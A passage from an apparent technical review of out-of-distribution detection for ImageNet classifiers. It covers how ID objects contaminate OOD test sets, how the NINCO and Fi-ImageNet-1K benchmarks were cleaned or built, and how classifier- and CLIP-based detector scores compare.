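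Bitterwolf and colleagues left images that were too unclear to judge out of the percentages. They report that at most 6.7% of any sample was unclear, but the cleaned samples they released suggest a higher share. According to Rozumnyi and colleagues, the cleaned SSB-easy sample has 151 images. If those are the 46.6% without an ID object, only about 324 of the 400 images entered the calculation, and the other 76 (19%) were left out as unclear or for some other reason. The true contamination rate in the sample could then be from 43% to 62%, depending on what those 76 images show. Even 43% is severe, but the inspection is not precise enough to justify the decimals in the table.

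### Why a better detector can look worse

The effect on the false positive rate follows from a simple weighted average. Let p be the share of contaminated images in the test set, a the share of contaminated images that the detector accepts, and f the share of true OOD images that it accepts. A tester wants to know f, but the benchmark gives

$$\text{measured FPR} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

Subtracting f from both sides gives an error of p(a − f). Contamination therefore inflates the false positive rate whenever the detector accepts contaminated images more often than true OOD images. Any useful detector should do this, and the error grows as the detector gets better at separating the two.

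Suppose 40% of a test set is contaminated, and compare two detectors with an ideal one that accepts 95% of all images with ID objects and no others:

| Detector | Contaminated images accepted (a) | True OOD images accepted (f) | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 38% |
| B | 90% | 20% | 48% |
| Ideal | 95% | 0% | 38% |

B is better than A on both kinds of image, but its measured false positive rate is 10 percentage points higher. B correctly accepts 40 points more of the contaminated images, which adds 0.4 × 40 = 16 points to the rate. It wrongly accepts 10 points fewer of the true OOD images, which removes only 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The ideal detector has the same measured rate as A.

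Bitterwolf and colleagues show real images on which this happens. In one, a pole stands beside an empty desert road. A vision transformer recognises the pole, which is an ID class, and accepts the image, so the test counts a false positive. A ResNet-50 recognises nothing with confidence and rejects the image, which the test counts as correct. Another photograph shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. The transformer identifies the oranges. The ResNet-50 mistakes the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence is low, so it rejects the image and is again counted as correct.

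The formula also gives a rough limit for each real test set. If a detector accepted contaminated images as often as ordinary ID images, its FPR95 could not fall below 0.95p. This limit is 56.5% for Places, 39.5% for SSB-hard and 4.7% for OpenImage-O. MCM's published FPR95 on Places is 44.69%, which is below the limit. Even if MCM rejected every true OOD image in Places, it would also have to reject about a quarter of the contaminated images to reach 44.69%. A low FPR95 on Places can therefore partly reflect a failure to detect ID objects.

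AUROC is an average over all images counted as OOD, so it is also a weighted average of its values on the contaminated and clean images. If contaminated images scored like ordinary ID images, their AUROC would be 50%. A perfect detector would then reach 1 − p/2, where p is the contaminated fraction, which gives 79.2% on SSB-hard and about 70% on Places.

The true rate f cannbe calculated from the measured rate and p alone, because a is also unknown. On SSB-hard, a measured FPR95 of 33.1% is consistent with any f from 0% to about 57%. Someone who has inspected a sample should therefore report the acceptance rates for clean and contaminated images separately. The rate for contaminated images also shows how often the detector picks up ID objects that are small or in the background.

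### Results before and after cleaning

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the effect by running one vision transformer with two scores, MSP and Mahalanobis, on the samples before and after cleaning. On Species, cleaning lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for Mahalanobis. On Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points. The contaminated samples had therefore reduced Mahalanobis's measured advantage over MSP by about 7 points on each dataset.

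The drop equals p(a − f), so dividing it by p gives the gap between the two acceptance rates. On Species, this gap is about 45 points for MSP and 58 points for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis is better at distinguishing images with ID objects from images without them, which the test should reward.

Rozumnyi and colleagues used a stronger classifier, EVA02-L, for a wider comparison on the full sets and the cleaned samples. Each table entry is again the lowest FPR95 among their 21 post-hoc detectors.

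| Test set | FPR95 on full set (%) | FPR95 on cleaned sample (%) | Images in cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN-1K-OOD | 48.2 | 35.7 | 235 |
| Species | 40.2 | 15.1 | 172 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1 | 24.0 | 208 |
| SSB-easy | 30.0 | 7.3 | 151 |
| Places | 25.3 | 9.2 | 153 |
| Textures | 21.2 | 9.7 | 288 |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0 | 12.3 | 309 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8 | 4.3 | 368 |
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2 | 0.5 | 383 |

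Cleaning changes the results most for heavily contaminated sets. SSB-easy seems almost as hard as SSB-hard on the full sets, where the gap is only 3.1 points, but on the cleaned samples the gap is 16.7 points. SSB's WordNet rule does separate easier from harder classes, but contamination hid most of the difference. After cleaning, SSB-easy goes from fourth hardest to fourth easiest of the eleven sets.

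Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector separately for each entry, so the numbers in one row can come from different detectors. For Species, the best detector is Mahalanobis on the full set and Mahalanobis++, a variant that first rescales all feature vectors to the same length, on the cleaned sample. Apart from sampling error, the drop between the two reported numbers is at least as large as the drop for the detector that was best on the full set, and no larger than the drop for the one that was best on the cleaned sample. The cleaned number also tends to look too good because it is the lowest of 21 results on a small sample.

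The same detector performed best both times on four of the eleven sets. On three of these, IN-1K-OOD, Textures and ImageNet-O, FPR95 still fell by 12.5, 11.5 and 5.7 points, so the change of detector can't explain the overall pattern.

The estimated acceptance rate on contaminated images, a, is roughly 75% for IN-1K-OOD, 55% for Textures and 41% for ImageNet-O, all well below the 95% for ordinary ID images. EVA02-L probably misses many ID objects that are small, partly hidden or unusual. If a later model accepted 95% of the contaminated Textures images and did equally well on the clean ones, the measured FPR95 would rise from 21.2% to about 31.5%. Contaminated sets could therefore become more misleading as models improve.

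### How Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a clean and challenging test set requires people to check the images. A classifier assigns high confidence both to images that contain an ID object and to the hardest true OOD images, so deleting every high-confidence image would clean the test set but also make it easy. A program that could separate the two groups would already be the detector that the benchmark is supposed to help researchers develop.

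They built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) on this principle. It has 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes, and the authors inspected every image themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers. They worked in four steps:

1. They chose a candidate class from an existing dataset or collected new images from the web, aiming for classes that were varied and challenging.
2. They used WordNet definitions, iNaturalist's classification of species and Wikipedia to decide whether the class could fall under any ID class.
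3. They looked at each image for ID objects. To help them keep 1,000 classes in mind, their software displayed the five ID classes that a vision transformer ranked highest for the image.
4. They removed the image if any part of an ID object was visible or if they could not decide. They also removed images without the intended OOD object, such as iNaturalist photographs of animal tracks or remains.

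The second step depends on how one reads an ID class name. ImageNet classes often have several keywords, and ImageNet's creators searched the web for each one, so an ID image may not fit all of them. The orangutan class, for example, includes the general word "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the scientific name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits only the general word. Bitterwolf and colleagues require an OOD image to fit none of the keywords, so they don't count Sumatran orangutans as OOD.

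This rule still allows close relatives that clearly fall outside the definition. The northern elephant seal can be OOD even though "sea lion" is an ID class, because, unlike sea lions, it has no external ears.

More than half of NINCO's classes come from the two most contaminated sources in the inspection, 35 from Species and three from Places. A poor source can therefore still yield a usable test set if someone inspects the images. Another seven classes are dishes from Food-101. Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, and MyNursingHome, a set of indoor objects, supplied four each. Ten classes were newly collected, two from iNaturalist and eight from other websites, and one came from ImageNet-21K.

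The classes range from very easy to nearly impossible for current detectors. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis score accepted no images of sweet peas but 98% of images of Galápagos fur seals, which models often mistake for sea lions. Other hard classes were cat-faced spiders (91%), often mistaken for barn spiders, and donuts (84%), often mistaken for bagels.

The 98% error rate points to a weakness in the detector rather than to mislabeled images or animals that nobody could tell apart. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked the images with a classifier trained to name all ImageNet-21K classes, which include "fur seal". It labeled 92% of the images as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions, so the pictures contain enough information to separate the two animals.

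Because the classes differ so much, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend computing FPR95 for each class, averaging the 64 values, and publishing the individual results as well. This average gives each class equal weight, whereas pooling the images gives more weight to large classes, so a paper should say which method it uses. NINCO's smallest class, the horse hoof clam, has 31 images, and its largest, the two-toed amphiuma (a salamander), has 176.

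NINCO's selection has limits. The authors chose the 64 classes by judgment, so an average over them does not estimate how often a detector will fail in a particular application. They generally trusted iNaturalist's species label for the main subject, although they checked the images for other objects. The transformer's five suggestions were more likely to remind them of objects that current models recognise, so any ID objects they missed are probably ones that these models also tend to miss, and a future model might detect them.

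The NINCO release also has 17 sets of synthetic images, including plain black and white images, coloured stripes and several kinds of noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues call these unit tests and suggest that a detector fails one if it accepts more than 10% of the images. These images can't contain an ID object, so a failure can't be blamed on known objects in the data. The vision transformer that did well on NINCO with Mahalanobis accepted every white image when combined with ViM.

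### Relabeling the ID images

Errors in ImageNet-1K's validation set can also contaminate a benchmark, because some ID test images show no ID object. The original labeling method helps explain these errors. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes how labellers saw one proposed label and decided whether it fit, rather than choosing among the 1,000 classes. Someone who sees an unfamiliar fish with the label "electric ray" may well agree.

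Several groups have since corrected the labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new human annotations for the validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). Two other projects reviewed in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* covered 40% and 20% of that set.

The most detailed attempt so far is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators, none of them experts in identifying species, relabeled all 50,000 images and drew a box around each object they labeled. They worked on groups of related classes, so nobody had to consider all 1,000 at once, and they studied the images of each class before they started labeling.

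For each image, the annotators could see the 20 classes that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, ranked highest, along with example pictures. Another model suggested boxes for up to five objects. Annotators who found no ID class could select "None of ImageNet classes", but were instructed to select "Not sure" if they had any doubt, so that the dataset would not lose valid images. In a second round, which was still in progress when the paper appeared, annotators went through the images again with suggestions from multimodal language models, which take images and text as input.

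Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one ID class. Their counts imply about 6,000 wrong labels. About 4,150 of the mislabeled images show a different ID class from the one on the label, which affects classification accuracy but not OOD detection, because the images are still ID. The other 1,886 images, or 3.8% of the validation set, show no ID class.

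ReImageNet also changes what some ID class names mean. Volkov and colleagues often revised a definition to match the images instead of discarding images that did not match it. They note that the class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and even tigers. The class "ear, spike, capitulum" refers to the grain-bearing part of a cereal plant, but most of its pictures show corn.

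A picture of an oncilla could therefore be OOD according to the dictionary but ID according to the images a classifier learned from. Bitterwolf and colleagues' rule relies on written definitions, so it does not settle such cases. ReImageNet's definitions don't fully settle them either, because they are based on the validation images, and the training images may differ. The safest choice for an OOD test is to leave out any class that could be ID according to either the dictionary or the training images.

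### Turning labeling mistakes into a test set

Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1K from the images that ReImageNet had not assigned to any class. They started with 2,597 candidates. ReImageNet's annotators had marked 474 of them as showing no ImageNet-1K class and 2,123 as uncertain. Volkov and colleagues count only 1,886 images without a class, and neither paper explains the difference. The relabeling was still in progress, so the two counts may come from different versions.

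An image without an ID label isn't automatically OOD, since the annotator may have missed or failed to recognise an object. Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore accepted an image only if they could say what it did show. Their annotators had five kinds of evidence for each image:

- a description by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which either named an ID class or gave its own specific label
- the results of a reverse image search, which could lead to the original photograph and its caption
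- the original ImageNet label
- pictures of the ID classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- a list of ID classes to which ReImageNet's annotators had often moved images with the same original label

The last two kinds of evidence help catch different mistakes. The model's ranking identifies ID classes that resemble the image, even those unrelated to the original label, while the list of common corrections identifies ID classes that people tend to confuse with that label, even those the model does not rank highly. For the fish labeled "electric ray", annotators had to rule out both groups before accepting "Denison barb" as an OOD label.

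The annotators reached their decisions in three stages:

1. Two people judged each image independently as OOD, ID or ambiguous. An OOD verdict required a specific name for the object and no ID object anywhere in the picture.
2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third person joined them to review the image. All three had to agree on a verdict, and otherwise the image counted as ambiguous.

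Only about a quarter of the candidates passed:

| ReImageNet's mark | Candidates | OOD | ID | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet-1K class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The first row shows that a test set can still contain ID objects after trained annotators have checked it. The annotators had decided that these 474 images showed no ID class, but 197 of them (42%) did. Those 197 misses amount to only about 0.4% of the ID images, but they make up a large share of the "none" verdicts because almost every image in the validation set shows an ID object.

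The same miss rate would leave a much smaller share of contaminated images if fewer of the candidates contained ID objects. If 57% of 1,000 candidate images contained an ID object, as in Species, missing 0.4% of those 570 images would leave about two contaminated images among more than 400 clean ones. The real number would probably be higher, because background objects are easier to miss than the main subject of a photograph.

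The 655 images, 1.3% of the 50,000 in the validation set, can also be used to estimate how much its errors affect other benchmarks, which usually count these images as ID. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of the whole validation set, or 47,500 images, including 65% of the 655, or 426. It then accepts 47,074 of the other 49,345 images. If all the ambiguous images count as ID, that is 95.4% of the ID images, so the threshold is slightly more lenient than intended and FPR95 rises a little. This effect is tiny compared with that of having ID objects in 40% or 50% of the OOD images.

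### What limits Fi-ImageNet-1K

Fi-ImageNet-1K has only 655 images across 522 classes, so most classes have a single image. Testers therefore can't measure which kinds of object a detector fails on, as they can with NINCO. They can at least report results separately for the 358 close siblings of the original class and for the other images.

A more basic limit is that the set contains only images that the original labelers got wrong. This makes the test hard, but it also means the set is unlike a random sample of unknown images. A wildlife camera, for example, will record many unknown animals that nobody would confuse with an ID class. A detector's FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1K is therefore likely to be much higher than its error rate in ordinary use.

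The mistaken labels may also make the test harder for a reason other than resemblance. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* points out that ImageNet's training and validation images went through the same labeling procedure, so the training set probably contains similar mistakes. If some of its "electric ray" images show Denison barbs, a classifier has learned from them to accept that fish. These training mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because vision-language models that never trained on ImageNet labels also do badly on the test, but nobody has measured how much they contribute.

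The requirement for a specific name also removes 980 ambiguous images. Some are damaged or empty, but others show objects that the annotators couldn't identify, which a deployed system will also encounter. GPT-5.4's descriptions may have influenced which images were kept, since objects that the model could name were probably easier for the annotators to name. This could give a small advantage to detectors that use the same model to list possible unknown classes.

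Reverse image search can identify a species from the photographer's caption even when the picture itself is inconclusive. In ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues traced a photograph of a snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", a species that looks almost identical to non-experts. Both snakes are ID classes, so the change made no difference to OOD detection. If only one had been on the ID list, a detector would have had to distinguish them from the pixels alone, without the source the annotators used. Most images in Fi-ImageNet-1K do seem to contain enough visual information, because vision-language models can separate them well when given the correct names.

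Some class boundaries are also open to dispute. One image originally labeled "weasel" shows a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel. Someone who uses "weasel" for the whole family would call the image ID, and a tester who applied the reading that Bitterwolf and colleagues used for the orangutan might leave it out. Other pairs include a black-footed cat labeled "lynx", a concert tuba labeled "French horn" and a diesel locomotive labeled "electric locomotive". The locomotives, however, clearly belong to different classes by definition.

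Anyone using the set can check how much such cases matter by marking the images with disputed labels and computing FPR95 with and without them. If 30 of the 655 images were in dispute and a detector accepted all 30, removing them would lower an FPR95 of 65.0% to 63.3%.

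## Closed-vocabulary tests: all known classes available beforehand

When the full list of ID classes is available before the test, the results depend on the model, the detection score and how the tester sets the threshold.

### Running the test

A test that other people can repeat follows these steps:

1. Fix the list of ID classes and the ID test images, and keep both the same for every OOD set.
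2. Choose a model and a detection score. If the score needs statistics, such as the average feature vector of each class, compute them from the training images.
3. If the score has adjustable settings, tune them on images that are not in the test. *One Model, Many Behaviors*, a comparison of 21 detectors on 56 differently trained ResNet-50 networks, retunes them for each network, because the default settings usually suit a network with standard training.
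4. Compute the score of every ID test image and put the threshold λ at the 5th percentile, so that 95% of the images pass.
5. Apply this threshold to each OOD set. Report FPR95 and AUROC for each set separately, along with ID classification accuracy.

Rozumnyi and colleagues use 48,365 ID images, so about 2,418 of them fall below λ. With the classifier EVA02-L and the Mahalanobis++ score, the detector accepts 65.0% of the 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1K and 16.9% of the 5,879 in NINCO. Pooling the two sets would give 21.7%, which would hide the detector's failure on Fi-ImageNet-1K.

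A benchmark can set the threshold on the same ID images it uses for evaluation, but a deployed system has to apply its threshold to new images. If the threshold is set so that 95% of 5,000 ID images pass, the share of new ID images that pass will usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of 95%, provided the new images come from the same distribution.

### Scores from a trained classifier

A classifier first turns an image x into a feature vector h(x), then turns that vector into one raw output, or logit, for each of the K classes. Call the logits z₁, …, z_K. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is

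$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

The energy score uses the same exponentials but doesn't divide by their sum:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)$$

Many papers define energy as the negative of this quantity, so that a low energy means ID.

The energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, whereas MSP depends only on the gaps between them. Suppose one image has logits of 10, 5 and 5, and another has 4, −1 and −1. Both have an MSP of 0.987, but their energy scores are 10.01 and 4.01. The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score, and this subtraction cancels the overall level.

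The Mahalanobis score works on the feature vectors instead. It needs the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features normally vary around these averages. Both come from the training images. The score is

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse of Σ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the features vary a lot. Suppose the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. A feature vector 2 units from the class average in the first direction gets a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. A vector only 1 unit away in the second direction gets 1²/0.25 = 4, so it counts as more unusual.

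Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the score, so only the vector's direction matters. For example, (6, 8) has length 10 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The relative Mahalanobis score takes the distance to each class and subtracts the distance to the average of all the training images, measured with their overall covariance. This lowers the score less for an image that is far from everything for some general reason than for one that is far from each class in particular. Relative Mahalanobis++ combines the two changes.

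### Eight classifiers and 21 detectors

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors, including these scores, on eight public image models. Six of the models are fully trained classifiers, and two are DINOv2 and DINOv3 with an added linear classifier. Five of the detectors use only the logits, four alter the network's activations or weights, ten use features, and two combine features with logits. Each FPR95 below is the lowest among the 21 detectors for that model and test set. Accuracy is measured against the corrected ImageNet-1K labels.

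| Model | ID accuracy (%) | NINCO | SSB-hard | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.9 | 59.4 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 80.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 89.2 | 32.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 73.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89.1 | 26.3 | 46.9 | 35.5 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B | 89.3 | 24.2 | 49.9 | 33.5 | 69.0 |
| DINOv2-g | 89.1 | 29.3 | 48.5 | 40.7 | 68.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 90.3 | 17.0 | 41.8 | 25.7 | 67.8 |
| EVA02-L | 91.5 | 16.9 | 33.1 | 18.8 | 65.0 |
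| DINOv3-7B | 90.1 | 18.1 | 51.4 | 38.4 | 64.4 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with EVA02-L lowers FPR95 by 42.5 points on NINCO and 40.0 on SSB-hard, but by only 15.2 on Fi-ImageNet-1K. The best FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1K is 64.4%, with DINOv3-7B, so even that detector accepts almost two-thirds of the unknown images.

For EVA02-L, the best detector is Mahalanobis++ on NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1K, ViM on SSB-hard and NECO, another score based on features, on ImageNet-OOD. A user has to pick a detector without knowing which unknown images will arrive. Results for individual detectors on Fi-ImageNet-1K show how much that choice matters:

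| FPR95 (%) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8 | 78.3 | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| Energy | 88.9 | 74.5 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0 | 69.2 | 66.7 | 93.0 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 74.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2 | 70.5 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
| ASH | 86.4 | 95.7 | 87.2 | 94.2 |

Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%. Plain Mahalanobis on DINOv3-7B is barely better than that, although the relative version with normalised features gives the best result in the comparison. Normalising the features improves plain Mahalanobis for seven of the eight models and makes it 0.2 points worse for the other, DINOv2-g.

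Relative Mahalanobis++ is the safest single choice on this test set because it is within 2.3 points of the best of the 21 detectors for every model. ASH, which had the best near-OOD result on OpenOOD v1.5 with a ResNet-50, does far worse than MSP on the other three models in the table and is close to random on two of them.

Two scores with similar FPR95 can also differ widely in AUROC. On EVA02-L, energy is only 2.2 points worse than Mahalanobis++ by FPR95, but its AUROC is 68.9% against 83.8%. Thresholds that accept more than 95% of ID images can account for at most about 1.7 points of this AUROC gap, so almost all of it comes from stricter thresholds. Mahalanobis++ is therefore a much better choice for a user willing to reject more ID images to stop more unknown ones.

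A detector that does well on photographs can still fail on simple synthetic images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM each failed several of their synthetic unit tests on at least 21 of 26 models. With one ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis accepted every plain black, white and grey image as in-distribution. A camera with a blocked lens could produce such images, so these tests are worth running before choosing a feature-based score.

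*One Model, Many Behaviors* shows that a detector's performance depends on the network it is paired with, even when the architecture stays the same. Across the networks, detectors and four kinds of OOD data in the study, the choice of network alone explains 9.7% of the variation in AUROC, the choice of detector alone explains 7.1%, and the particular combination of the two explains 21.1%. A ranking of detectors on one ResNet-50 may therefore not hold on another ResNet-50.

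The same study provides evidence on Yang and colleagues' suspicion that newer detectors gain mostly from how they treat misclassified ID images. It compares the OOD images with correctly classified and misclassified ID images separately. Detection is usually worse for the misclassified ones, but with the standard ResNet-50 every detector still does better than chance, so the detectors pick up something beyond the classifier's mistakes.

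### What larger pretraining explains

All the models that beat ResNet-50 in the comparison above learned from more data than ImageNet-1K, but they also differ in architecture and size. Bitterwolf and colleagues have a closer comparison. They tested the same kind of vision transformer with and without earlier training on ImageNet-21K, and averaged FPR95 over the 64 NINCO classes:

| Training of the ViT-B | ID accuracy (%) | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
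|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K only | 81.1 | 69.5 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| ImageNet-21K first | 86.0 | 51.9 | 27.5 | 31.2 |

Pretraining improves MSP by 17.6 points and Mahalanobis by 32.5. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that it helps by raising classification accuracy, which improves scores based on confidence, and by producing features that better separate known from unknown classes.

Accuracy alone can't explain the second gain. BiT-m, a convolutional network with ImageNet-21K pretraining, is only 82.3% accurate, lower than many of the networks trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Its best FPR95 is 40.7%, while the best results of the twelve networks without extra pretraining range from 53.7% to 64.1%.

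More data does not always help, however, and the kind of training evidently matters too. Adding JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, to the training of the network EfficientNet-B7 raised its accuracy from 84.9% to 86.8% but worsened its best FPR95 on NINCO from 53.7% to 55.7%. Two CLIP models fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1K reached 49.1% and 53.7%, while two others with an intermediate stage of training on a 12,000-class part of ImageNet reached 40.1% and 39.1%.

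*One Model, Many Behaviors* finds almost no overall relation between accuracy and FPR95 among its 56 ResNet-50 networks (rank correlation −0.04). A modern training recipe from the software library TorchVision raised accuracy from 76.19% to 80.92%, but the average FPR95 over all detectors and test sets also rose, from 42.05% to 62.90%. The recipe mixes training images together and softens their labels, and the resulting features are more compressed. These averages include very easy OOD images such as handwritten digits, so they don't measure near OOD detection, but they show that a more accurate classifier can be a worse basis for a detector.

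Pretraining can also help because the model has already seen labeled examples of the supposedly unknown classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested for this on NINCO by comparing classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K to those that do not. The benefit of pretraining did not differ noticeably between the two groups.

Training on ImageNet-21K labels may matter more for test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K. In the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, ConvNeXtV2-L, which trained on these labels, and DINOv3-7B, which did not, have almost the same ID accuracy. They are also close on NINCO, and DINOv3-7B is 3.4 points better on Fi-ImageNet-1K. But it is 9.6 points worse on SSB-hard and 12.7 points worse on ImageNet-OOD, which both take their classes from ImageNet-21K. The two models also differ in size, training data and fine-tuning, so this comparison suggests that the labels have an effect but can't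 isolate it.

### Models that know only the class names

The same test can be run on a vision-language model without any ImageNet training images. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave eight such models the 1,000 ID class names and averaged each name's text vectors over eight prompt templates. As logits, they used the cosine similarities between the image vector and these averages, divided by a temperature of 0.01.

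The comparison covered seven scores, including MCM, energy and the entropy of the softmax shares, which is low when one name gets most of the total. Another, GL-MCM, is the usual MCM score plus the largest softmax share in any small patch of the image. This can help the detector accept an ID image whose object fills only a corner of the picture.

| Model | ID accuracy (%) | Best FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1K (%) |
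|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 73.5 | 87.0 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| AIMv2-L | 83.2 | 82.9 |
| MetaCLIP2-H/14 | 86.6 | 76.3 |
| PE-Core-L/14 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 87.8 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2-g | 88.6 | 71.8 |

GL-MCM gave the lowest FPR95 for four of the models and entropy for the other four. The best models are not far behind trained classifiers of similar accuracy. SigLIP2-g reaches 71.8%, compared with 69.2% for ConvNeXt-B and 73.3% for SwinV2-B, although its figure is the best result from a smaller set of detectors.

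The gap is much larger on NINCO, where MCM has an average FPR95 of 60.9% across the eight vision-language models, while the best detectors for the eight supervised models average 27.9%. Some of this difference comes from comparing one detector with the best of 21. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found MCM weak in a direct test. With a large CLIP model, its FPR95 averaged 67.1% over the NINCO classes, worse than the best result for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K, 62.1%.

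Fi-ImageNet-1K stands out for supervised classifiers but not for MCM, whose average FPR95 is 79.7% on Fi-ImageNet-1K, 78.2% on SSB-hard and 82.0% on IN-1K-OOD. ID objects in SSB-hard and IN-1K-OOD inflate the FPR95 on those sets, but the NINCO result doesn't have this problem. Using only the class names seems to be a handicap on many kinds of near OOD images.

### Learning the prompt from a few images

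Prompt learning uses some ID images to adapt a vision-language model while leaving its two encoders unchanged. The method CoOp (Context Optimization) replaces the words "a photo of a" with M learned vectors ω₁, …, ω_M. For class k, the text encoder receives

$$t_k = (\omega_1, \omega_2, \ldots, \omega_M, c_k)$$

where c_k is the usual representation of the class name. The vectors need not correspond to any English words. Training compares each ID image with the text features of all classes, turns the similarities into softmax shares, and adjusts the vectors to raise the share of the correct class. With 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, training changes 8,192 numbers in a system with about 150 million.

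CoOp is trained for classification, with no training signal for which inputs to reject. Sayem and Ibrahim (2025), in *Prompt Optimization Meets Subspace Representation Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that it can also pull the text features toward the background of the training images. If most of the beagles in the training set stand on grass, the learned text features for "beagle" may also match grass.

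LoCoOp uses that background as a substitute for OOD images. It compares each local region of a training image with all the class names and ranks the classes. If the correct class is not among the top C, the method treats the region as irrelevant to the ID classes. With ImageNet-1K, Sayem and Ibrahim use C = 100, so a patch of grass counts as background if "beagle" comes 300th for it. Training then raises the entropy of the softmax shares for such regions, which means making them match all names about equally. Writing J for the set of these regions and p_i for the shares in region i, the loss is

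$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda_{\text{ent}} \sum_{i\in J} H(p_i)$$

where L_CE is CoOp's classification loss, H is entropy and λ_ent sets the weight of the second term.

With 16 images per class, Sayem and Ibrahim report an average FPR95 on the four conventional sets of 37.27% for CoOp scored with MCM and 30.02% for LoCoOp scored with GL-MCM. In a second comparison, they score both with GL-MCM, and CoOp reaches 30.92%. Most of LoCoOp's apparent advantage in FPR95 thus comes from the score rather than from what it learned. LoCoOp still has a higher AUROC, 93.14% against 91.58%.

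### A second text encoder for "no"

CLIP handles negation badly. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that it could not reliably match a picture of a dog with a text about a photo without a cat. The paper's method, CLIPN, adds a second text encoder that learns the meaning of negated texts. This encoder starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder, and its input combines a caption or class name with learned vectors that stand for "a photo without".

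CLIPN trains on about three million general pairs of images and captions, so it needs no images of the ID classes. For an image with feature f and a text j with ordinary feature g_j and negated feature g_j^no, it computes

$$p^{\text{no}}_j = \frac{\exp(f\cdot g^{\text{no}}_j/\tau)}{\exp(f\cdot g_j/\tau)+\exp(f\cdot g^{\text{no}}_j/\tau)}$$

This is the probability that "no" is the right answer for text j. One loss lowers it for an image's own caption and raises it for the other captions in the batch. That treats every other caption as false of the image, which can be wrong, for instance when two images in the batch both show dogs. The other loss pushes the ordinary and negated versions of each text apart.

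At test time, CLIPN also has the ordinary softmax share p_j of each ID name. Wang and colleagues propose two scores. "Competing-to-win" takes the class with the largest share and uses 1 − p^no for that class alone. "Agreeing-to-differ" uses all the classes:

$$S(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K}(1-p^{\text{no}}_j)\,p_j$$

Agreeing-to-differ multiplies each class name's share by its "yes" probability, adds the results, and subtracts the sum from 1 to get the probability of an extra "unknown" class. Suppose three names have shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and "no" probabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. Competing-to-win uses only the top class, whose "yes" probability of 0.6 exceeds its "no" probability of 0.4, so it accepts the image. Agreeing-to-differ gives 0.24 + 0.07 + 0.025 = 0.335, which leaves 0.665 for the unknown class. This is more than any ID name gets, so the rule rejects the image. Neither decision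 needs a threshold from ID images, but the published FPR95 figures still use one, set in the usual way.

On the four conventional sets, agreeing-to-differ reaches an AUROC of 93.10% and an FPR95 of 31.10%, compared with 90.76% and 42.74% for MCM. Competing-to-win's FPR95 of 38.59% is better than MCM's, but its AUROC of 86.35% is worse. Part of the gain over MCM may be due to a different starting model, because CLIPN starts from a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, while the MCM figures come from the original paper by Ming and colleagues.

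### How NegPrompt learns what a class is not

NegPrompt (Li et al.) also compares images with negated class names, but it keeps CLIP's single text encoder and learns only from ID images. Training has two stages.

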